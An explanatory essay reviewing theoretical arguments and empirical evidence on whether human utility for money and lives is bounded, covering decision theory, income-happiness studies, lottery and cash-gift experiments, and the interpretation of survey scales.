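# Is Human Utility for Money and Lives Bounded? The Empirical Evidence

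## What does "bounded utility" mean, and what evidence could show it?

In economics and decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes according to how good they are for a person, or how strongly the person prefers them. The function is bounded if its value never exceeds some finite ceiling, however much of a good the person gets. A utility function can also have a floor, but the dispute over money and lives is mostly about the ceiling. In risky choices, a person whose utility has no ceiling will accept almost any risk if the prize is large enough, while a person whose utility has a ceiling will refuse some risks no matter how large the prize is.

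### Less, nothing more, and never past a limit

A made-up table in Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) illustrates bounded utility. It gives a family a utility of 5 at an income of £500 a year, 6 at £1,000, 7 at £2,000 and 8 at £5,000. Ramsey labelled the utility of 8 "Bliss" and treated it as the most that income could bring.

Marginal utility is the value of one extra unit. Each extra pound adds 1/500 of a point between £500 and £1,000, but only 1/3,000 between £2,000 and £5,000. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Ramsey was writing about saving, but if the same numbers apply to gambling, a family facing even odds of £500 and £5,000 has an expected utility of (5 + 8)/2 = 6.5. A certain £2,000 is worth 7, so the family should take it, even though the gamble pays £2,750 on average. Utility cannot exceed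 8, even with an income of £10 million.

People often confuse three claims about the utility of money: that each extra unit adds less, that past some point extra units add nothing, and that total utility has a ceiling. The mathematician Gabriel Cramer made two of them in a 1728 letter about the St. Petersburg game, a coin-tossing bet with an infinite average payout. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* recounts, Cramer held that a sensible person would get no more pleasure from a gigantic sum than from 10 or 20 million coins. This is the second claim, known as satiation, and it implies a ceiling. For readers who thought more money was always worth something, Cramer suggested instead that utility is the square root of the amount of money. Each coin then adds less than the one before, but utility has no ceiling, because quadrupling the money always doubles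 it. Daniel Bernoulli's better-known proposal of 1738, that utility is logarithmic, has no ceiling either.

It is also possible to have a ceiling without satiation. The function x/(1+x) is the simplest example.

| Wealth x | Logarithm of x (base 10) | x/(1+x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.909 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 0.999999 |

Every tenfold increase in wealth adds 1 to its base-10 logarithm, so the logarithm eventually passes any number, although it takes a fortune with a hundred zeros to reach 100. The function x/(1+x), where x is wealth, also rises with every dollar but never reaches 1.

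In both columns the value of an extra dollar shrinks towards zero, so finding that it shrinks does not settle anything about a ceiling. What matters is the speed. Additions that shrink like 1/x still pile up without limit, and additions that shrink like 1/x² do not. (In the isoelastic family that economists usually fit, where a one per cent rise in income always cuts the value of an extra dollar by the same η per cent, a ceiling exists only if η is above 1.)

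Ramsey recognized that if enjoyment never stops rising with wealth, it either goes to infinity or approaches a finite limit. He dismissed the infinite case on the ground that economic causes alone could produce only a finite rate of enjoyment. This may well be right, but he assumed it, and his paper offers no data to support it.

### A ceiling needs a scale

Suppose we know only that a person prefers more money to less. We can record this ranking by labelling each sum with its dollar amount x, which has no upper limit, or with x/(1+x), which always stays below 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls such labels ordinal utilities, meaning that they represent only the order of the options. Whether an ordinal utility is bounded therefore depends on the choice of labels rather than on the person's preferences.

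Whether utility is bounded becomes a meaningful question once the gaps between utility numbers mean something, and lotteries are the usual way to give them meaning. In the encyclopedia's example, a person ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam. The person is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok must be at 3/4. If Amsterdam is at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok must be at 4, which is still three quarters of the way up.

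The only changes such a scale allows are multiplying every utility by a positive number and adding a constant. These changes can move a ceiling but can't create or remove one, so "a ceiling of 8" is uninformative by itself. We can learn something from the ratio of the distance between the person's present utility and the ceiling to the change in utility from some familiar gain or loss.

Researchers can also construct a scale without lotteries. One way is to use trade-offs over time. If an hour of pleasure exactly makes up for three hours of mild pain, and moments count equally and add up, then the pleasure is three times as intense as the pain. Another is to use trade-offs between people, by asking how many small benefits someone would judge equal to one large benefit. Researchers can also ask people how intense a feeling is. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, defended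 this approach against the common view that feelings are too private to measure. They compared pleasure and pain to loudness and temperature, where people's reports follow orderly functions that are similar from person to person.

A person's utility can be bounded on one of these scales and unbounded on another. Suppose someone's felt wellbeing, w, rises with the logarithm of income without limit, but they choose gambles to maximise the expected value of w/(1+w). The scale built from their choices between lotteries then has a ceiling, while the scale of their feelings has none. Their preferences are coherent and reflect only caution about risking wellbeing.

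The widest gap is between the utility that guides choices, which Kahneman and colleagues call decision utility, and the utility a person feels, which they call experienced utility. They illustrate this gap with a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives an electric shock. Every morning the patient has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters, so the toasters have equal decision utility even though the experiences of using them are very different.

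People with normal memories do something similar. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 participants held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would repeat, 69 per cent chose the longer one. It involved more pain in total but ended less painfully, and the participants were choosing by memory. When the experiment was repeated with 37 new people, 65 per cent chose the longer trial.

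For money, this means that happiness can plateau while people will still strive or gamble for more. For lives, the gap between what makes people happy and what they want is probably larger. A donor can want a distant stranger to survive without ever learning whether it happened, so a limit on the donor's warm feeling would not be a limit on how much the donor wants people saved.

### A test by choices

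For the utility that guides choices, there is a test that needs only a refusal. A person is now at s, with utility u(s). They can take a gamble that yields a prize x with probability p and otherwise leaves them at some worse outcome l. A person who maximises expected utility turns it down when

p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(l) ≤ u(s).

Moving the terms around gives p·(u(x) − u(s)) ≤ (1 − p)·(u(s) − u(l)), and dividing by p gives

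u(x) − u(s) ≤ (1/p − 1)·(u(s) − u(l)).

The right-hand side does not depend on the prize. If the person would refuse *whatever* the prize, then every possible prize obeys this limit, and therefore so does the ceiling:

ceiling − u(s) ≤ (1/p − 1)·(u(s) − u(l)).

If someone with $200,000 would refuse to stake half of it on a 1 per cent chance of winning any fortune, however large, then no fortune can raise their utility by more than 99 times the amount that losing $100,000 would lower it. The 99 is 1/p − 1, where p is the chance of winning.

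That is a loose limit. Under logarithmic utility, it takes 99 doublings of wealth to offset the risk of one halving at these odds. The person would accept only if winning left them with more than 2⁹⁹ times their present wealth, or roughly 10³⁵ dollars. So a person whose utility has no ceiling would still refuse the gamble for any prize that anyone on Earth could pay. By contrast, someone with the bounded utility x/(1+x), where x is wealth as a multiple of present wealth, would refuse it for any prize at all whenever the chance of winning was one in four or less.

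The game theorist Robert Aumann used the same reasoning in 1977 with life as the stake. Lehmann's *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarizes his argument. If utility had no ceiling, then for any chance of winning, however small, some prize would be good enough to justify giving up a long and happy life for that chance, even though death was the likely result. Aumann found this very unreasonable and concluded that utility should be bounded. Lehmann noticed that someone might refuse the gamble because they rank a long and happy life infinitely above death, in which case the refusal would not be evidence of a ceiling. In the formula, u(s) − u(l) would be infinite and the limit would disappear. Half of one's wealth is therefore a better stake.

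A variant works for lives saved and needs no loss. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, the philosophers Beckstead and Thomas define a "timid" attitude, on which saving some number n of lives with probability p is no worse than saving any larger number N, however large, with probability 0.999p. If saving nobody has utility 0, an expected-utility maximiser with this attitude must have p·u(n) ≥ 0.999p·u(N) for every such N, so saving any number of lives is worth at most about 0.1 per cent more than saving n. The alternative, which they call "reckless", is also unattractive. For years of happy life, it means giving up a certain 100 more years for a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast but finite span.

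The weak point of the test is its premise that people maximise expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed that people can also give small probabilities less than their full weight. One weighting that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Buchak's work replaces p with p². A 1 per cent chance then counts as one in ten thousand, and the multiplier in the test rises from 99 to 9,999. If a person ignores small chances altogether, as the naturalist Buffon recommended in 1777 for chances of one in ten thousand or less, refusing the gamble puts no limit on the value of the prize. People may refuse a gamble at long odds because the prize is worth little more to them than what they have, or because they give the chance of winning little weight, so refusals at moderate odds are better evidence.

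### Why no finite set of data settles it

Some well-known axioms of rational choice imply a ceiling on utility without any appeal to data. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) explains that utility has to be bounded in the statistician Leonard Savage's system because the theory splits the world into infinitely many possible events and requires people to have preferences over every conceivable way of attaching outcomes to them. Savage had not planned this. According to Arrow and Priebsch's *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* (2014), the first edition of his book treats bounded utility as a reasonable but awkward extra assumption, and the second edition includes a footnote saying that the axioms already imply it.

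The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same claim for the older axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, but its argument only excludes a prize of *infinite* value. Logarithmic utility is unbounded, yet it gives every finite sum a finite value and satisfies those axioms as long as each lottery has finitely many outcomes. *Utility need not be bounded*, a forum post, reworks Savage's axioms to allow unbounded utility. Anyone who chooses Savage's version because it implies a ceiling needs a separate reason to believe in the ceiling. All of these axioms are conditions on ideally coherent preferences, so they don't show what real people want.

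Observations cover only a limited range of prizes, so they can't show whether utility is bounded beyond that range. Suppose the logarithm fits a person's choices perfectly up to a fortune of B = $1 billion. Beyond B, the curve could continue as the (natural) logarithm, or as log(B) + 1 − B/x, which has the same height and slope at B but never adds more than one further unit. Similarly, a curve that follows x/(1+x) up to $1 billion could continue as a logarithm with a matching slope, which would make it unbounded. In each case, the observations fit the bounded and unbounded versions equally well. The choice test has the same problem because it uses the phrase "whatever the prize", and nobody can offer every prize.

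Arguments that seem to derive a ceiling on utility from small bets rely on extrapolation. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare consider a person who, at every level of wealth, turns down even odds of losing $100 or winning $110. The value of an extra dollar must then fall to at most 10/11 of its previous level with each further $210, so the person also refuses even odds of losing $1,000 or winning any amount. The mathematics is fine, but the result depends on the person refusing the small bet at every level of wealth. A forum post titled *Rabin's Paradox* objects that if the person starts taking the small bet after the first $100,000, utility could be unbounded.

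Data can make a ceiling at a given level more or less plausible. Each accepted gamble sets a minimum for that ceiling. If the person with $200,000 stakes half of it on a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, winning must raise their utility by at least 9 times as much as losing would lower it, so any ceiling must be at least that far above their present utility. Enough choices like this can rule out every low ceiling, but never one far above the utility of the largest prize offered.

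Refusing a gamble is evidence for bounded utility, and that evidence is strongest when the rival utility curves disagree about prizes that people can picture. At a 25 per cent chance and the same stake, logarithmic utility recommends the gamble if winning would leave the person with more than eight times their present wealth, or $1.6 million. Someone who understands the odds and still refuses at $1 billion does not have logarithmic utility over that range, and a ceiling not far above their present position becomes a plausible explanation. Refusing the same prize at a one-in-a-million chance would be almost no evidence of a ceiling, because logarithmic utility also recommends refusing at those odds.

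## Does happiness stop rising with income?

If people stopped feeling better once their income passed some level, their experienced utility would be satiated in money. Researchers have looked for that level by comparing how people at different incomes say they feel. The published conclusion has changed four times since 2010, and three of those changes came from re-analysing one data set.

### The $75,000 plateau

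Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup telephone survey that reached about 1,000 US residents a day. They distinguished emotional wellbeing from life evaluation. For emotional wellbeing, interviewers asked yes-or-no questions about whether people had smiled or laughed a lot the previous day, and whether they had felt happiness, enjoyment, worry, sadness or stress for much of it. For life evaluation, people rated their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best).

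Kahneman and Deaton tested for satiation by comparing neighbouring income groups. Reports of positive feelings were 0.8 percentage points higher in households on $90,000–120,000 than in those on $60,000–90,000, and reports of worry and sadness were 1.3 points lower. In households above $120,000, positive feelings were only 0.35 points higher than in the $90,000–120,000 group, and worry and sadness were almost the same. Neither of these last two differences was statistically significant, even though the two groups included about 113,000 people. The ladder score was 0.23 of a step higher in the richer group in both comparisons.

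People's daily feelings stopped improving above a certain income, but their judgements of their lives kept rising with income, at least up to incomes well over $120,000. The famous figure of $75,000 is just the midpoint of the income bracket in which daily feelings seemed to level off.

Kahneman and Deaton were careful to say that they had measured differences between people, not changes within a person's life. Someone whose pay goes from $100,000 to $150,000 may well be delighted for a while. (Nor do comparisons between households settle the Easterlin paradox, the observation that Americans on average became no more satisfied as their economy grew, which *Economic development and emotional well-being* recounts.)

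### Reports by phone

*Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) used an app to ask 33,391 employed US adults, at random moments of the day, how they felt right then. They answered on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good", which Killingsworth converted to 0 to 100. The app typically asked three times a day for several weeks, producing about 1.7 million reports in total.

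Average wellbeing rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income. Each one-unit increase in natural log income was associated with an increase in wellbeing of 0.109 standard deviations for incomes up to $80,000 and 0.110 above that. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread around the average.) The participants were volunteers, not a representative sample, although their incomes closely matched the census distribution.

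Killingsworth suspected that the yes-or-no questions had produced the earlier plateau. A person who answers "yes" to having felt happy cannot report feeling happier still. In the studies that found a plateau, more than 70 per cent of answers from even the poorest group were at the top of the scale for positive feelings, and at higher incomes well over 80 per cent were. On the continuous scale, only 5.5 per cent of answers were at the top.

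Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked on the problem together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), they agreed that the 2010 questions had a ceiling effect, so the answers could separate unhappy people from everyone else but could not distinguish degrees of happiness. They compared the questions to a test of mental functioning so easy that nearly every healthy person gets full marks. Such a test measures dementia but is of little use for comparing the intelligence of healthy people.

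If the 2010 questions measured unhappiness, the plateau should reappear among the unhappiest people in the phone data. The three researchers tested this with quantile regression, which estimates how a chosen percentile of happiness, rather than the average, changes with income. At the 15th percentile (the score that 15 per cent of people at a given income fall below), happiness rose by 1.90 points per log unit of income up to $100,000, and by a statistically insignificant 0.34 points above it. At the 30th percentile, the increases were nearly equal, at 1.33 points below $100,000 and 1.21 above. At the 85th percentile, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it.

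If happiness had a ceiling and money brought people towards it, the curve should show nearly the opposite pattern, flattening first among the happiest. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that it flattens among the least happy because a high income does not relieve miseries such as bereavement or clinical depression.

All these differences are small. Median happiness at a household income of $250,000 was about five points out of 100 higher than at $15,000. In the Gallup data, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as having a headache.

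### Jumps and kinks

The joint paper split incomes at $100,000 because that was the 2010 threshold adjusted for inflation. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, asked what would happen if the split were placed wherever it fitted the phone data best. Let w be wellbeing, y income and τ the income at which the relationship changes. Bennedsen kept the model that earlier researchers had used, which fits two separate lines:

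w = α + β·ln(y) when y ≤ τ

w = γ + δ·ln(y) when y > τ

In the jump model, the lines have separate starting points (α and γ) and slopes (β and δ), so they need not meet at τ. Bennedsen tried different values of τ, and about $200,000 gave the smallest sum of squared errors. Above that income, the line was flat, both for the average and at every percentile from the 15th to the 85th. Bennedsen called this "some evidence" for a plateau and asked for more research.

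This plateau is odd because the upper line starts higher than the lower one ends, so the model implies that wellbeing jumps as a household's income crosses $200,000 and then stops responding to money. Nobody has suggested why it would jump there. The flat line is also based on only three income bands, because the survey recorded incomes in bands and the public data have no more than that above $200,000.

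Derlin, Keldenich and Knabe (2026), in *Connecting the dots*, refitted the same data with a curve that may bend but may not break:

w = a + b·ln(y) when y ≤ τ

w = a + b·ln(y) + c·(ln(y) − ln(τ)) when y > τ

At y = τ the added term is zero, so the two parts meet. The slope is b below the kink and b + c above it, and satiation requires b + c to be zero or less. With the kink at $200,000, average wellbeing no longer showed a plateau, and of the five percentiles they examined, only the 15th still did. The table gives their estimates for the average at four possible kinks, in standard deviations of wellbeing per log unit of income.

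| Kink at | Slope below | Slope above | Standard error of slope above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.114 | 0.112 | 0.017 |
| $200,000 | 0.116 | 0.090 | 0.034 |
| $300,000 | 0.118 | 0.021 | 0.062 |
| $500,000 | 0.117 | −0.276 | 0.223 |

In the last column, where the kink is at $300,000, the slope above the kink is close to zero, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.14. The interval includes both zero and the slope below the kink, so the data are compatible with happiness levelling off at $300,000 and with no change there at all.

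The best-fitting kink was at $500,000, but the evidence for it is weaker than the steep negative slope suggests. Only about 400 people, 1.2 per cent of the sample, had incomes above $500,000. The researchers put all of them in one bracket and assigned them an income of $625,000, whether they earned $510,000 or $50 million. Between $500,000 and $625,000, a slope of −0.276 is a fall in happiness of only 0.06 standard deviations. These 400 people were about 0.09 standard deviations less happy than the line from lower incomes would predict, with a standard error of about 0.05. The change in slope has a p-value of 0.082, which is below the 10 per cent threshold that Derlin and colleagues use but above the more common 5 per cent one.

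The jump model fits slightly better, as it must with an extra free parameter. The kink model is still more believable, since feelings are unlikely to jump at a particular income. Neither is likely to be exactly right, and Derlin and colleagues recommend smoother curves or several kinks. The phone data are good evidence against a general plateau at $75,000 or $100,000, but their evidence about incomes above $300,000 is weak and conflicting. In Nautilus' *Does More Money Make Us Happier?* (2023), however, Killingsworth described the data as pretty good up to around $500,000 a year and expected happiness to keep rising for a while beyond that.

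### How flat is a line that never stops rising?

If wellbeing rises linearly with the logarithm of income, going from $20,000 to $60,000 adds as much wellbeing as going from $60,000 to $180,000. At a slope of 0.114 standard deviations per log unit, each doubling of income adds about 0.08 standard deviations (0.114 × ln 2).

To gain one standard deviation, a household would need 1/0.114 ≈ 8.8 more log units of income, which means multiplying its income by e^8.8, or roughly 6,500. A household at the sample's median income of $85,000 would need about $550 million a year. The gain from each extra dollar shrinks quickly as income rises. An extra $10,000 adds about 0.021 standard deviations at an income of $50,000 and about 0.002 at $500,000.

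The slope also varies widely between people. Killingsworth asked participants how important money was to them. The slope was 0.149 among those one standard deviation above the mean on this question and 0.035 among those one standard deviation below it. Raising wellbeing by one standard deviation would take an 800-fold rise in income at the steeper slope and a rise of more than two trillion-fold at the shallower one. For people with the shallower slope, a logarithmic relationship is therefore no different in practice from a plateau.

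Even so, a good logarithmic fit is poor evidence that wellbeing has no ceiling. The bounded curve from the previous section follows the logarithm up to some income B and adds at most one more log unit after that. If B is $500,000, wellbeing can never rise more than 0.114 standard deviations above its level at that income. At $625,000, the income the researchers assigned to their top bracket, the bounded curve is less than 0.003 standard deviations below the unbounded one. With 400 people in the bracket, sampling error alone is about 0.05 standard deviations, nearly twenty times that gap. A ceiling could therefore lie just above the highest incomes in the data without this sample being precise enough to show it.

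### Millionaires

To include richer people, Killingsworth's 2024 study compared the life satisfaction of about 33,000 working adults in the phone project with that of two wealthy groups from older studies. The groups were 2,129 millionaires and 49 people, each worth more than $125 million, from the 1983 Forbes list of the richest Americans. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires?*, people with low incomes averaged just above 4 on a 7-point scale and the wealthy groups averaged close to 6. The gap between the wealthy and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners. BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) reported that the wealthy were also significantly happier than people earning over $500,000 a year.

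If this comparison is sound, happiness does not plateau anywhere near $500,000. But there are good reasons to be cautious about it, and most of them are visible in the study that supplied the larger group, *The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018). The study used data that a market research firm had collected in 17 countries for a financial institution. Fewer than a quarter of the respondents lived in the United States, whereas everyone in the phone sample did.

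The millionaires also qualified by wealth, not income, and more than a third of them reported a personal income below $50,000 a year, which makes those people hard to place on a curve of happiness against income. The Forbes group is tiny, and its data predate the phone data by decades. Neither group reported feelings from moment to moment, so the comparison covers only life satisfaction. Even Kahneman and Deaton had found no plateau in people's evaluations of their lives.

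Comparisons within each group of millionaires avoid most of these problems, and they show much smaller differences. In the sample of 2,129, average life satisfaction stayed between 5.79 and 5.97 out of 7 across the four bands of wealth. Compared with people worth $1.5–2.9 million, those worth $3–7.9 million were no more satisfied, those worth $8–14.9 million were more satisfied by 0.15 standard deviations, and those worth $15 million or more were more satisfied by 0.10, though this last difference was only marginally significant. In a second sample of 2,026 millionaires, only people worth over $10 million were happier than those worth $1–1.9 million, by 0.16 standard deviations.

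Differences this small do not show a plateau, because a logarithm also predicts small differences. At the slope from the phone reports, seven times as much money adds about 0.22 standard deviations. Life satisfaction correlates more strongly with income than momentary feelings do (0.17 versus 0.09 in Killingsworth's data), so a logarithm fitted to life satisfaction would predict a larger gap. The gap among the millionaires is much smaller than that prediction, which is mild evidence that the curve flattens among the rich even when plotted against log money. But this conflicts with the wide gap between the wealthy groups and high earners in Killingsworth's comparison, though differences between the surveys may explain part of that gap.

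Donnelly and colleagues also asked everyone in the second group who had rated their happiness below 10 how much more wealth would raise it by one point. The most common answer, from 37 per cent, was that no increase would change it, while 22 per cent chose a doubling. The pattern was the same at every level of wealth. The most common answer suggests satiation, but Donnelly and colleagues point out that some people may have meant that the sum needed was unrealistically large.

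### Lottery prizes and gifts of cash

None of the studies so far shows that money causes the differences in happiness. Cheerful people may earn more, and health or education may raise both income and mood. Lotteries help isolate the effect of money because chance decides which players get rich.

In 2016, the economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini sent questionnaires to almost 5,000 Swedish lottery players, years after most of the draws. The Swedish Institute for Social Research's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life* reports that the study covered 3,334 players, of whom just over 400 had won at least 1.5 million kronor, or roughly $230,000. Large winners were more satisfied with their lives than small winners and non-winners, and the difference persisted more than ten years after the win. Most had kept a significant part of the money. They were much more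 satisfied with their finances but no more satisfied with their health or relationships. When asked separately how happy they were, large winners scored slightly higher, but the researchers could not distinguish this effect from zero, according to Stockholm University's *Does winning the lottery make you happier?*

The happiness result is too imprecise to show whether the 2010 pattern holds here, with money improving people's view of their lives but not their feelings. Spread over 30 years, $230,000 is less than $8,000 a year. For a household on $50,000, that is a rise of about 15 per cent, which would correspond to a gain of less than 0.02 standard deviations at the slope found in the American phone reports. Some prizes were larger, but a study with about 400 winners of large prizes could easily miss an effect of this size.

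Cash gifts allow a cleaner test, though mostly at lower incomes. *Paying for Happiness* (Kilburn, Handa and colleagues, 2018) studied 3,365 very poor households in Malawi, where a programme paid households in a randomly chosen half of the village clusters and made the rest wait. After a year of payments, caregivers in the paid households reported higher life satisfaction than those in households still waiting.

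Dwyer and Dunn's *Wealth redistribution promotes happiness* (2022) covered a much wider range of incomes. Two wealthy donors gave $10,000 to each of 200 people in seven countries, and a control group received nothing. The recipients became substantially happier. According to Kaiser and Oswald's *Inequality, well-being, and the problem of the unknown reporting function* (2022), the gains lasted at least six months and shrank linearly with the logarithm of the recipient's income. Pinker's *How Happy Can a Windfall Make You?* reports that within the same country, people earning $10,000 a year gained twice as much happiness as people earning $100,000.

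That ratio is surprisingly small. If happiness followed the logarithm of annual income and the gift were added to one year's income, someone on $10,000 would gain ln(2) and someone on $100,000 would gain ln(1.1), so the poorer person should have gained about seven times as much. The excitement of an unexpected gift may be part of the explanation. Dwyer thought it had contributed to the results and would probably fade.

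Basic Income Today's *Small study suggests money can buy happiness* reports that the benefit appeared only in households with incomes below $123,000, and it mentions another cash experiment that found no improvement in psychological wellbeing for up to 15 weeks. The $123,000 cutoff does not show that happiness stops rising at that income. For a household at that level, a $10,000 gift raises income by 8 per cent for one year, and the phone-report slope implies a gain of less than 0.01 standard deviations, which is far too small for an experiment on 200 people to detect.

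To find a plateau, a cash experiment would have to multiply the incomes of people who are already rich, and no donor has offered to fund one. Even that experiment would measure only how people's happiness ratings change with money. As Kaiser and Oswald point out, those ratings depend both on how money affects feelings and on how people turn feelings into numbers.

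## Can a survey scale with a top score reveal a limit to wellbeing?

Answers on a scale from 0 to 10 stop at 10 because the survey's designers set that maximum, and they would stop there even if wellbeing had no limit.

### The reporting function

Oswald (2008), in *On the Curvature of the Reporting Function*, gave the name "reporting function" to the rule by which people turn feelings into numbers. If y is a person's income, h(y) their actual happiness and r the reporting function, the survey records

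R(y) = r(h(y)).

Researchers see only R. The table shows two made-up people, Anna and Ben, who give the same answer at every income. (The two happiness columns have separate units.)

| Income | Answer, 0 to 10 | Anna's happiness | Ben's happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| $60,000 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 3 |
| $180,000 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| $1,980,000 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99 |

Suppose Anna and Ben give the same survey answers as each other at every income. Anna reports her happiness exactly as it is, and it never reaches 10. Ben's happiness is proportional to his income and has no ceiling, but he reports a happiness of h as 10h/(1+h), which is always below 10. Nobody could tell from their answers alone which of them has bounded happiness.

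Differentiating R twice shows what the answers can establish:

R′ = r′·h′

R″ = r″·(h′)² + r′·h″

If people give higher answers when they are happier (r′ > 0), then answers that rise with income imply that happiness rises too. The curvature of the answers, R″, is less informative because it mixes the curvature of happiness with the curvature of reporting. Ben's happiness has no curvature (h″ = 0), so all the flattening in his answers comes from r″. Oswald's more realistic example is a person who keeps feeling better but is reluctant to mark the top of the form. Removing the top of the scale would not solve this, since people could still understate large differences.

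A survey scale can also hide a limit. If people exaggerate small differences near the top of the scale, their answers can rise steadily over the range of incomes surveyed even as their happiness approaches a limit. So the straight line in Killingsworth's phone data does not show that happiness itself rises linearly with the logarithm of income.

To compare self-reports with a known quantity, Oswald asked 219 students to mark how tall they felt on a line from "very short" to "very tall", and then measured their height. For men and women separately, the relationship between reported and measured height was consistent with a straight line. This is encouraging, but heights vary so little that a logarithmic curve drawn from 0 at 150 cm to 10 at 200 cm is never more than 0.4 of a point from a straight line. The experiment therefore can't show how people would report happiness that varied a hundredfold.

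### Relabelling the steps

*The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) makes a more radical objection. If answers only put feelings in order, any other increasing numbers would do as well. Suppose two people in one group both answer 7, while in another group one person answers 5 and the other 10. The second group has the higher average, at 7.5. But if the difference in feeling between 7 and 10 is small, we could relabel the 10 as an 8. The second group's average would then be 6.5, below the first group's 7.

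Bond and Lang concluded that the conditions for ranking two groups by average happiness are unlikely ever to hold. In a 2018 working paper, they re-examined nine well-known findings, on subjects such as marriage, children and disability, and could not obtain any of them without making assumptions about how happiness is distributed.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked how strangely people would have to use a scale for this to matter. They proved that no relabelling can reverse a result that has the same direction at every cut-off on the scale. If a richer group has a larger share of people above 3, above 4 and above every other step, it ranks higher under any labels. This also requires that differences between people on the same step don't outweigh the differences between steps, a condition their data supported. The proof doesn't cover the two groups in the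 example, because the second has more people both above and below 7.

For each result that fails, Kaiser and Lepinteur measured how uneven the gaps between neighbouring labels would have to be to flip the result. Their measure, C, is the standard deviation of those gaps divided by the largest standard deviation possible on a scale of that length. C is 0 when the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole scale.

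They then estimated C for 1,268 UK residents in four ways. They told a random half of the sample to treat a life satisfaction scale as linear and compared the answers of the two halves, which gave a C of 0.105. Repeating Oswald's exercise gave 0.111 for height and 0.151 for weight. They also had people move sliders to show how far apart the steps felt, which gave 0.105, and 42 per cent indicated that the steps were evenly spaced. Kaiser and Lepinteur treat values up to 0.15 as plausible.

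They used this measure to re-examine 28,513 estimates from 72 published papers on wellbeing. About 60 per cent of the estimates could change sign under some relabelling, but only 18 per cent could do so under a relabelling with C below 0.15. Almost none of the papers' main estimates that were significant at the 5 per cent level changed sign under such mild relabellings. Bond and Lang are right that such reversals are possible, but most of them require people to use the scale in ways that nobody has observed.

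The relative sizes of effects were much less robust. In comparisons between people, unemployment was associated with as large a loss of wellbeing as a fall of 2.37 log units in household income, which divides income by about 11. Under plausible relabellings, the equivalent fall ranged from 1.32 to 3.29 log units, which divides income by about 4 to 27.

Whether wellbeing has a ceiling depends on how the gain from one doubling of income compares with the gain from the next. If each doubling adds 80 per cent as much wellbeing as the one before, all the doublings together can never add more than five times what the first one adds.

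Suppose each doubling of income moves a person's answer up one step, from 5 to 6, then to 7. If the steps narrow evenly towards the top of the scale with C = 0.15, the second doubling adds 17 per cent less happiness than the first, and the third adds 21 per cent less than the second. If the steps widen at the same rate, each doubling adds 10 to 15 per cent more than the last. The same answers could therefore mean that happiness is levelling off or that it is speeding up, and both readings are within the range Kaiser and Lepinteur consider plausible. Their experiment doesn't show which is right, because the estimated steps were widest at the bottom of the scale with the instruction method and at the top with the height method.

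They also point to Kaiser and Oswald's finding that people's chance of leaving a job, partner or home falls in nearly a straight line as their reported satisfaction rises. This suggests that each step on the scale reflects an equal change in true satisfaction, if the chance of leaving also falls in a straight line as true satisfaction rises. But a probability can't fall below zero, so that couldn't hold if satisfaction had no upper limit.

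Even perfectly even steps would leave open how wide a range of feeling the top score covers, which C does not measure.

### A ceiling by assumption

The Dutch economist Bernard van Praag proposed a bounded welfare function of income in 1968, and he and his colleagues, the Leyden school, spent decades fitting it to surveys. They asked people which household incomes they would call very bad, bad, insufficient, sufficient, good and very good. In one typical response that van Praag (1988), in *The Relativity of the Welfare Concept*, reproduces, the amounts were 25, 35, 45, 70, 120 and 160. The school assumed that people choose the amounts so that each label marks an equal step in welfare, and it fitted the curve

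U(y) = Φ((ln y − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ is the average of the person's log answers and σ is their spread. U runs from 0 to 1. It cannot exceed 1 whatever answers people give, so the fitted curve would have a ceiling even if welfare did not.

*Empirical comparison of the shape of welfare functions* (van Herwaarden and Kapteyn, 1981) compared van Praag's curve with 12 alternatives, using about 14,000 respondents. Van Praag's curve fitted the data better than 11 of them, but the logarithm, which is unbounded, fitted slightly better. Van Herwaarden and Kapteyn still suggested keeping van Praag's curve, for theoretical and practical reasons.

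A table in van Praag's paper shows why the logarithm fits well. For about 500 Americans, the average answers for the six labels, on a standardised log scale, were −1.29, −0.78, −0.26, 0.26, 0.76 and 1.31. The gaps are almost equal, at 0.50 to 0.55. If each label is an equal step in welfare, each step requires about the same percentage rise in income, as a logarithm implies. The bounded curve, with the labels at the midpoints of six equal bands, would give gaps of about 0.7 at both ends and between 0.4 and 0.5 in the middle.

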